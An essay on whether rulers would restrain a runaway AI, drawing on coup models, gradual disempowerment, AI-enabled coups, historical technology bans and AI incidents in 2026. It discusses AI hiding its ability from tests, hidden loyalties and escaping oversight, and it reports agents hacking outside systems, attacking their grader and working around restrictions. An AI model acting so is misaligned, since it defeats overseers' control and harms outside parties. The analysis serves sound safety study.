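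The threat of a foreign enemy may also restrain an AI less than it restrains a general. The general expects to lose everything if the enemy wins. An AI would have less to lose if copies of it would survive in other countries, or if it could pursue its goals as well under the new regime as under the old. If it had nothing to lose, E would drop out of the formula, and the AI would stay loyal only if b ≥ G − c. The greatest strength the ruler could safely allow it would fall from 3 to about 1.2, hardly more than that of her own guard. She would then have a 38% chance of beating the weaker enemy, compared with 60% under a human general, and would be under great pressure to allow the AI more strength.

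An AI's ability can also jump. A general rarely becomes twice as able overnight, but a ministry's AI might after an update. This would double the AI's strength unless somebody halved its resources on the same day. The model also assumes that the ruler can see how able her servant is. Saddam misjudged this at the start of the war, when he assumed that good party members would make good commanders, but he could correct his mistake after watching them fight. An AI that recognised when it was being tested could hide some of its ability as well as its intentions.

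The ruler has to take the general's ambitions as she finds them, but developers try to shape what an AI wants, which works in her favour. If they could raise b to 0.7, a coup would never be worth attempting, however strong the AI became. AI companies hope to do this, and if they succeed, the ruler has little reason to worry under either model. But she needs to know that they have succeeded, and she would learn it from the same tests.

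### Useful at every step

In these models, the servant has to decide to betray somebody, but gradual disempowerment, the slow hand-over of decisions to AI, does not require betrayal. Kulveit and colleagues examine it in the economy, culture and the state.

It would start in the economy, where firms would adopt AI because it is easy to copy, works without rest and eventually makes better decisions than managers. Labour laws and payroll taxes also make human workers more expensive, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Employers and students would then stop investing in skills they expected AI to acquire, so fewer people could do the work and firms would depend more on AI. Wages might give little warning, because in a simple simulation in the paper they rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

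Culture would change at the same time. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that limit, and faster than societies learn to resist them. Many people would also come to rely on AI for friendship and advice, and would object if a government tried to take the AI away.

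Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to today's oil-rich states, which can pay their supporters without taxing the public. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, but automated forces might not. Ministers would still sign laws, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

These changes could reinforce one another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income to make up for lost wages, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for money, which would give the state leverage over them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend part of that profit on lobbying against limits on it.

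For most of this process, a head of government gains power over her citizens. Her own position weakens only when she can no longer judge the advice she gets or manage without it. This may happen gradually.

One good objection is that if every AI did what its owner wanted, a ruler could ask hers to warn her when she was becoming too dependent on it, and it might notice sooner than any human adviser. Kulveit and colleagues answer that controlling each system isn't enough, because anyone who held back would still lose ground to competitors. That is persuasive for a company with many competitors, but less so for a government that can impose the same limits on every company in the country. Its competitors are other governments, so much depends on whether they can agree on limits.

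The slow hand-over also needs AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while firms and armies still needed people for some essential work, those people would keep some bargaining power.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) worries more about the people who own or control AI than about the machines, which he doubts would be the ones to gain. Once these people no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He thinks rule by such an elite might be little better than an AI takeover. He presents this as an extreme and unlikely case, but if he is right about who would gain, self-interest would encourage elites to go ahead with the changes that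 leave everyone else powerless.

Carvalho also expects AI companies to gain leverage over governments, since they could cut off a country's access to systems it depends on. A president might therefore see the owner of an AI company as a rival long before she saw the AI as one. Restricting the company could slow the AI's development, while taking over the project could speed it up.

### An AI that obeys one person

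Some people might want AI because it would let them take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing a country has needed many helpers, who can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and members of parliament voted the order down within three hours. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group or even one person might not need them.

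Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him personally. A company executive could secretly train systems to be loyal to him before the government buys them, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup before anyone else had anything comparable.

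A ruler could be tempted to replace human subordinates with an AI even if it were unreliable. Suppose that a president can seize full power only if twenty commanders all obey, and that each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12%. An AI that could replace them would improve her odds even if it had only a 50% chance of obeying. If it disobeyed, it might simply refuse to act, or she might have given an army to a runaway AI.

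So a desire for power could make some people hurry to build AI, contrary to the everyday argument that it would hold AI back. It would prevent a runaway AI only if they could make sure the AI obeyed them, and they might spend heavily on that. But someone plotting to seize power has to work in secret, so he couldn't consult most of the people who could find his mistakes. He would also want to remove any training that made the AI refuse illegal orders, and could easily damage other safeguards in the process.

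In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that an attempted coup would make it very easy for a badly aligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could hardly use other people to keep it in check. But according to another comment in the same discussion, if somebody ordered AI systems to take over a country and they then handed him the power, that would be good evidence that people can control AI. Both can be right, since the plotter would find out whether the AI would hand him the power only after it had won.

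Safeguards against coups also help against runaway AI in some respects. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for hidden loyalties, training them not to assist coups, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems. To an inspector, a hidden loyalty to a founder would probably look similar to a hidden goal of the AI's own. Legislators and judges who don't worry about runaway AI may still fund such inspections because they worry about a president becoming too powerful.

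### People who welcome a successor

A few influential people reportedly don't mind if machines replace humanity. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Google co-founder Larry Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has "reportedly" called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI speciesist, meaning that they unfairly favour one's own species. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what he believes now or would do.

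Richard Sutton, who used to work at Google DeepMind, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Jacobin quotes a talk in which he said that AI might displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". He told the magazine's writer that human understanding and consciousness could carry on without biological humans.

Sutton is a respected scientist who can influence other researchers, but he can't order a large company to build anything. Page has more power, because he and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Google's parent company. If Page does hold the views attributed to him, the everyday argument is wrong about at least one member of the elite, though other members could still stop him.

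### Watching the servants

Supporters of the everyday argument can reply that rulers have had thousands of years of practice at this. They set up rival security forces, scatter army units, make commanders communicate through headquarters and promote people who would lose out if the regime changed. A ruler could similarly buy AI systems from competing companies, have each check the others' work, keep them from communicating freely and never let one system control both the weapons and the reports about them.

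A ruler could also do things to an AI that no king could do to a general. Her engineers could stage a thousand fake opportunities for a coup and see how the AI reacted. They could run it twice from the same starting point with one detail changed, read the reasoning it wrote down, and restore an earlier version if they disliked the result. If these methods worked well, AI would be much easier to supervise than people.

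But some of the old methods work because people differ. Suppose a coup needs the support of at least five of ten guard units, and each unit has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If their loyalties are independent, the chance of enough support is about 0.16%. If all ten are copies of one AI, they are probably all loyal or all disloyal, so the chance is about 10%. The real gap is smaller because human guards persuade and imitate one another.

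Copies also make testing more efficient, since a ruler can learn about all of them by testing one well. With the error rates used earlier, a single clean result would lower the 10% risk to just under 3%. But if the AI recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass, the risk would stay at 10% for every copy at once.

Suspicion also creates problems for a ruler. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other in dictatorships. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives her more to fear if she falls, so she chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence. Their examples of the resulting disasters include Mao's Great Leap Forward, which better-informed subordinates could not stop. A dictator like this might have her AI watched constantly but have nobody left who understood what they were seeing, or who dared to tell her.

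The historian Yuval Noah Harari likewise thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. In an interview for Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argued that Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies might still resist an AI that had learned to manipulate an American president. In a dictatorship, the AI may need to manipulate only one person. His argument is weaker if those institutions all take advice from the same AI instead of using their own judgement, because they would then resemble the ten copied guards.

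### Telling the two pictures apart

Governments have so far mostly treated AI as a valuable thing to own or command. The American order of June 2026 kept two of Anthropic's models from foreigners, and the Pentagon threatened the company with a law that lets the government direct private industry. Neither suggests that American leaders feared AI would replace them. But this is weak evidence, because we wouldn't expect rulers to see AI as a rival before it could be one.

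How rulers treat AI as it becomes more capable will be more informative. If they see it as a rival, they will probably tighten its permissions after each big improvement, even if that means losing some money or military strength, just as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi kept his army weak to protect himself. They might even choose a less capable model for the most sensitive work, as Egorov and Sonin's theory would predict. If they see it only as a tool, they will probably loosen its permissions as they come to trust it, and stop replacing the officials who used to do the work as they retire.

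Outsiders could measure some of this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many major corporate decisions it makes and how much it spends without supervision. For governments, the most useful measure might be how long a ministry or an army could work with its AI switched off, which a country could test with a yearly drill. If a ruler refused to hold the drill because it would be too disruptive, that would itself show how dependent the government had become.

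It would also help to know what kind of obedience leaders ask for. A president who wants military AI to refuse unlawful orders, including her own, is accepting a limit on her power for everyone's safety. If she wants every refusal removed, she is treating AI as a tool to use against other people. Whether she is also creating a rival depends on how well her engineers can control the AI's goals, and they may be slow to tell her if they can't.

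## How rulers have treated technologies that threatened them

If rulers stop technologies that threaten their power, history should contain examples. The most famous examples involve railways, printing and guns, but historians now doubt parts of all three accounts. Recent cases, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the treaty that saved the ozone layer, are better documented, but few of them involved a ruler who feared losing power.

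### Why some rulers block change

In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of railway, Britain 9,797 and Germany 5,856. The Habsburg empire, which ruled Austria, Hungary and much of central Europe, had 1,357, and Russia had 501. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) examines why a country would go without a technology that was making its neighbours rich.

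Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the people who block a new technology are those who have power and expect the technology to take it from them. A common explanation is that people block technologies that would lose them money, but the Luddites, skilled English weavers whom machines had put out of work, could not stop the machines. Fear of losing money also doesn't explain why anyone powerful enough to ban a factory would do so, since they could let it open and tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson's conclusion is very close to the everyday argument that those in power will prevent a runaway AI because it threatens their power.

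Some invented figures show how their model works. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler. If she bans a new industry, her old businesses earn her 5, and enforcing the ban costs 2. If she allows the industry and stays in power, she can collect 10 from it in tax. If her chance of staying in power is 90% either way, a ban is worth 90 + 5 − 2 = 93 to her and allowing the industry is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99, so she allows it. If the industry would reduce her chance to 80%, allowing it is worth only 88, so she bans it. The new industrialists could promise her a pension if she lost power, but she would then have no way to make them pay it.

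*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a fuller model, in which rulers who fear losing power block change only in some circumstances. A ruler in this model starts with an advantage over her challengers, because replacing her is disruptive. New technology reduces this advantage, for instance by enriching people who then spend money on politics. It also makes unrest harder to predict. A ruler who knows that two of her ten provinces are rebellious can send all her troops there, but if an upheaval leaves her unsure where to expect rebellion, she may have to spread them over all ten. But blocking the technology also gives her subjects a reason to replace her, because they know that a new ruler would introduce it.

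Let α be the factor by which the technology enlarges the economy, μ the ruler's advantage if she allows it, and γμ her larger advantage if she doesn't. She allows it if

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

On the left is her chance of keeping power if she allows the technology, multiplied by the size of the economy she would then control. On the right is her chance if she blocks it, with an economy of size 1. Neither chance can exceed 100%. With α = 1.2 and γ = 3, three rulers get these results:

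| Ruler | Keeps power if she blocks | Keeps power if she allows | Value of blocking | Value of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure (μ = 0.05) | 45% | 55% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Fairly secure (μ = 0.2) | 90% | 70% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very secure (μ = 0.45) | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 1.14 |

An insecure ruler has too many competitors to deny people a technology they want, and a very secure ruler has little to fear from it. Only a ruler in between blocks it, and a foreign enemy can change her mind. Suppose a neighbour has a 50% chance of conquering her country if she blocks the technology and a 40% chance if she allows it. Blocking is then worth 0.45 to her and allowing about 0.50, so she allows it.

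Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why British landowners, whose power was safe in the House of Lords, put up with factories that would eventually cost them money. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade until American warships arrived in 1853, after which the country industrialised quickly. Acemoglu and Robinson call such readings of history "necessarily speculative".

If the model is right, an American president is unlikely to block AI, because she faces both strong competition at home and a powerful rival abroad. The model also predicts that a very secure dictator would allow AI, but this prediction may be wrong. Such a dictator can safely allow railways because no railway owner is strong enough to overthrow her. A runaway AI might be strong enough, so she would have as much reason as anyone to block it, if she noticed the difference.

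### Railways and the fear of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 economics prize with Simon Johnson for what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described as research on how political institutions shape the wealth of nations. However, researchers who study railways give a more complicated account of Acemoglu and Robinson's railway examples.

Emperor Francis I of Austria is their clearest case of a ruler who blocked a technology out of fear. He refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to a historian they quote. Swittalek's *Frühe Bahnen der K. u. K. Monarchie* confirms that in 1830 Francis rejected the Rothschild bank's application to build a line. But engineers had been building a 129-kilometre horse-drawn railway from Linz to Budweis since 1824, and they laid out the northern part so that locomotives could use it later.

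Francis died in 1835. His successor licensed the Rothschild line a year later, and in 1841 the government approved a plan to build the main lines itself. These decisions don't fit Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that the old policy lasted until the revolution of 1848. By 1846 Austria had 1,367 kilometres of track, slightly less than France, according to *Into an Uncertain Future* (2009).

The Habsburgs also learned to use railways against revolution. In 1848 the government hurried to start a line over the Semmering pass, partly to get unemployed rebels out of Vienna, and employed at least 10,000 people on the project. *Named for Imperial Highnesses* describes a Vienna station that the builders had to keep low so that the guns at the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of sight to the city centre in an uprising.

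Tsar Nicholas I of Russia had the most power to lose, yet he wanted railways more than his ministers did. In 1835 Franz Anton von Gerstner, the engineer who had begun the Austrian horse railway, offered to build a network across Russia in return for a twenty-year monopoly. Kolpakov (2021), in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, reconstructs the debate that followed. The finance minister, Yegor Kankrin, thought that railways would not pay and that moving an army by rail would take too many wagons. His one political worry was that peasants who lost their work as carters would become restless. Nicholas let Gerstner build a short line outside St Petersburg, sent two engineers to study American railways for a year, and in February 1842 overruled most of his ministers and ordered a line to Moscow.

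Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built one railway in Nicholas's reign because the state feared social change, but Kolpakov describes decisions to build three. Nefedov (2021), in *On the formation of the phenomenon of the economic lag of Russia*, tested the idea that opposition from the nobility held back Russian industry but did not confirm it. He writes that the tsar wanted railways for military reasons, while officials expected them to lose money and kept private companies out, partly to reserve the capital in state banks for foreign policy.

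Russia was slow to build railways largely because Nicholas I's advisers underestimated them. After defeat in the Crimean War, his son Alexander II built railways on a large scale. Industry grew, workers gathered in the cities, and in 1905 there was a revolution. Those who had feared that railways would bring political change were right, but a tsar who blocked them for that reason would still have had to face foreign armies that travelled by train.

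Even the ruler who clearly did block a railway out of fear delayed it by only about six years. A ban on dangerous AI would have to outlast the ruler who imposed it, and her successor might lift it, just as Ferdinand allowed the railway.

### Printing and guns

Historians have disputed the claim, found in many books, that two Ottoman sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515 because it threatened their authority or that of religious scholars. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers took up in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. According to Ann Blair's 2023 tribute to Schwartz, the rumour goes back to an unsupported claim that the French writer André Thevet made in 1584. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the bans unfounded.

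Other evidence suggests that the sultans tolerated printed books. *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (Leber, 2025) reports that in 1588 Murad III allowed two Italian merchants to import books printed in Arabic. When a later sultan licensed a press in 1727, his decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing. But the press produced few books, and *The Arabic Print Revolution* (Ayalon) dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. Since little printing followed even when a sultan encouraged it, the earlier lack of printing is poor evidence of a ban.

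There was probably some resistance to printing. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) quotes an early European account, which says the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed, and that public clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer. If that is accurate, a widely shared custom may have kept printing out without any order from a sultan.

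The most popular story of a country giving up a weapon is about Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and let it dwindle. The samurai had an obvious motive, since a farmer with a gun could kill a man who had trained with a sword all his life.

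Later historians have explained the decline more simply. Japan was mostly at peace for over two centuries, so its armies needed few new guns. The shoguns controlled guns but didn't abolish them. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes villages where farmers kept guns to drive animals off their crops. The shoguns could safely let their army fall behind only while no foreign power threatened them. Once the American warships came, Japan rearmed as fast as it could.

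### A search for better comparisons

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, who was himself optimistic about elites, looked for past events that might show how policymakers would handle AGI. He did this for MIRI, and he and Luke Muehlhauser settled on six features of a good comparison:

1. The danger arrives at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. Avoiding it may require difficult cooperation between countries.
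4. Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to prevent it.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Sinick thought climate change a poor comparison because it lacks the fifth feature. Its harms fall mostly on disadvantaged people in poor countries, so policymakers have much less to fear from it than from AGI. He also expected it to do far less damage. Some economists have since estimated heavy losses. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, for example, wrote in 2015 that unchecked warming could cut average world income about 23% by 2100, though such estimates vary widely with the method. Even if the high figures are right, a leader who retires in 2030 will suffer little of the damage herself.

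He found smallpox only somewhat similar. The disease was still killing about two million people a year in the 1960s, and countries worked together to eradicate it by 1979. But people had known it for millennia, and several countries had already eliminated it. Eradication also saved rich countries money, since the United States was spending about $100 million a year on vaccination to keep the disease out.

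The response to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, looked more promising. Sinick thought governments might have acted surprisingly fast, but he had summarised only the first 100 pages of one book. MIRI called this part of the work "very shallow" and said it needed more study before even "initial thoughts" were possible.

Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals. When instruments detected unexplained emissions of one banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the gas to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

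However, the motive had little to do with power. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent many cases of skin cancer. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Governments might treat a dangerous AI the same way if a safe one were nearly as useful and cost only a little more.

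The 2008 financial crisis worried Sinick more, although his account relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder. He called the decisions that led to the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI successfully. Senior officials had ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born, and some risks belonged to no agency, so everyone could leave them to somebody else. He also thought key people had neglected unlikely disasters. But many bankers had no strong reason to avoid a crisis, and some earned large bonuses before it, so they may have seen the danger and carried on.

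*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether managers who traded or packaged mortgages foresaw the collapse in house prices, by examining their own home purchases. Those who foresaw it should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average, the managers studied did neither, and some bought more property. This suggests that even people who worked with mortgages every day didn't recognise the danger, though their bonuses may have discouraged them from looking.

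### Leaders who feared for their lives

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best test of motive among these cases, because a nuclear war might have killed the leaders on both sides and their families. Sinick thought these leaders made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. He counted this as evidence that elites would handle AI badly, even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%, but warned that he was guessing from a shallow look. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even.

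Historians have since found more dangers that the leaders did not know about or could not control. The Americans planning an invasion of Cuba did not know that the Soviet Union had short-range nuclear weapons there. American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it, though the details are uncertain.

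Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021) describes how Kennedy and Khrushchev repeatedly misread each other during the Cuban missile crisis but drew back because both feared nuclear war. Optimists can reasonably cite that outcome, since fear helped end the crisis even though it had not prevented it. But the two leaders could still retreat on the thirteenth day because most of their weapons required an order to fire. People who discovered a runaway AI at a similarly late stage might no longer be able to stop it.

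### Giving up biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. *Elites and AI* quotes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, calling this "a shining example of relinquishment". Joy thought the country gave up these weapons because they take enormous effort to develop but are easy to copy, so American research could end up arming terrorists and hostile states. A government could make the same argument against building a superintelligence, since anyone who stole the finished system would have it too.

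Nixon also gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. His military advisers doubted they would be reliable in battle, and he had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, as Jonathan Tucker recounts in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). A president who gave up superintelligence might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not require routine inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside an organisation called Biopreparat that appeared to do civilian research. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) as the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat,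 and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Soviet leaders therefore took a risk with their own population to get a biological weapon that their main rival had given up. Some of those involved believed that the Americans were cheating as well, and without inspections it was hard to prove otherwise. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary business. If they are wrong, an AI treaty could fail in the same way.

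### Restraint that people forget

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people have held back technologies more often than most assume, and that this is easy to miss because abandoned projects leave little behind. People who think that nobody ever holds back a useful technology may be looking only at technologies that exist.

In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards a bomb or kept the option open before giving it up, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Some countries stopped under American pressure or in return for American protection, which suggests that a powerful country can get others to give up a dangerous technology while keeping it for itself.

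Katja Grace gives a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, geoengineering and nuclear power. It also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. She is interested in cloning and genetic engineering because countries have mostly avoided them without a treaty, even though pursuing them might make a country more competitive. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies in 2018, his government imprisoned him.

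These successes differ in kind. Grace suggests that some weapons may not have been useful enough. A bomb takes years and a lot of money to build, and a genetically improved child would take two decades to become a productive adult, so neither tempts a leader as much as an AI system that could be useful next year. Public disgust, cost and cautious officials also explain more of these cases than rulers' fear of losing power does. That is still encouraging, because it means restraint doesn't depend on rulers seeing AI as a rival.

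### The cases side by side

The main cases differ a good deal in motive, foresight and capacity:

| Case | Motive | Foresight | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habsburg steam railways, 1830 | Strong | Partly right | Strong at home | A delay of about six years |
| CFCs | Moderate | Good by 1987 | Strong, with few makers and good substitutes | Near-complete phase-out |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Mixed | Poor | Divided among agencies | Crisis |
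| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very strong | Poor until late | Incomplete, even over their own forces | Retreat at the last moment |
| Biological weapons after 1969 | Moderate | Good | Strong at home, weak abroad | American programme ended, Soviet one grew |

The ratings are rough judgements, and five hand-picked cases can't give a success rate. But in the clearest success, over CFCs, leaders had only a moderate motive and an easy solution, while the leaders with the strongest motive came closest to catastrophe. If the pattern holds for AI, making it easier to control would help more than making rulers more afraid of it.

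Any such record is also likely to understate how often elites prevent disasters. Suppose 100 serious dangers arise and people prevent 80 of them. If historians write about all 20 disasters but only a quarter of the successes, a reader will find 20 of each and conclude that people fail half the time. Historians can also make the opposite error, by crediting people with preventing disasters that were never going to happen. And the record can't include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it.

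In none of these cases did the technology itself resist control. When Francis refused a railway in Austria, the railway could not act to get around his decision. Germs come closest to an exception, because they can spread without anyone's help. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it. By one common estimate it killed 700,000 people, and its descendants circulated for about thirty years. No government could recall the virus, even though it could not plan or anticipate what doctors would do.

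## Whether warnings move those in power to act

The optimists' case depends on people acting once they can see the danger, as predicted in Schubert's essay on sleepwalk bias, Barnett's forecast of regulation and the argument that Muehlhauser credited to Shulman. This prediction was hard to test while the danger existed mostly in arguments and laboratory studies. But in 2026, AI systems did things in the real world that their makers had not intended and did not always notice, and companies and governments had to decide how to respond.

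### The incidents of 2026

That summer, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He writes that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs.

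Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents, in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Google also confirmed a break-in by one of its models, and so did Meta, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

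On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

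None of this was a loss of control in the strict sense of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people could still switch the models off. Anthropic said the website actions had minimal effects. The two-month delay may be the most worrying detail, because being able to shut down a model in seconds does little good if the company doesn't learn for weeks that the model has done something wrong.

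Amodei thought the Hugging Face incident mattered because of what more capable agents with the same faults could do. He worried that in six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Company heads have tended to expect AI progress slightly too soon, so the danger may come later. But if he is roughly right, anyone who wanted to act on the warning had a year or two at most.

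### What the companies stopped

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Anthropic also announced a training pause, and both companies asked METR to review what had happened. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter that both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

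OpenAI soon had to stop again, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before the public can.

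In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). This is how the optimists would hope a company responds to a warning sign, but the sacrifice was modest, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

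In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on safety could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The heads of some other large AI companies soon joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not slow AI development.

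In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for new laws and listed steps that Anthropic had taken without them. One was to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend it if he is unhappy with progress by January.

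EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers only pretraining, so the rest of Anthropic's research and development can continue. That matters because, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI's abilities than bigger training runs have.

After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

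### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Few companies would give up that much time for show. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, the delay halves that lead. Amodei also wrote that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, and the delay would shrink a lead of that size by 12% to 23%.

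In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. The world may gain less than that, since other companies can keep training while Anthropic waits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a leading firm that pauses on its own reduces the danger, but only until a rival catches up.

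Suppose a company trains a new leading model every 90 days and uses each one to build the next. If research stopped completely during the 14-day wait, the cycle would lengthen to 104 days, or by about 16%. This is a rough upper limit. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the true slowdown is probably much less.

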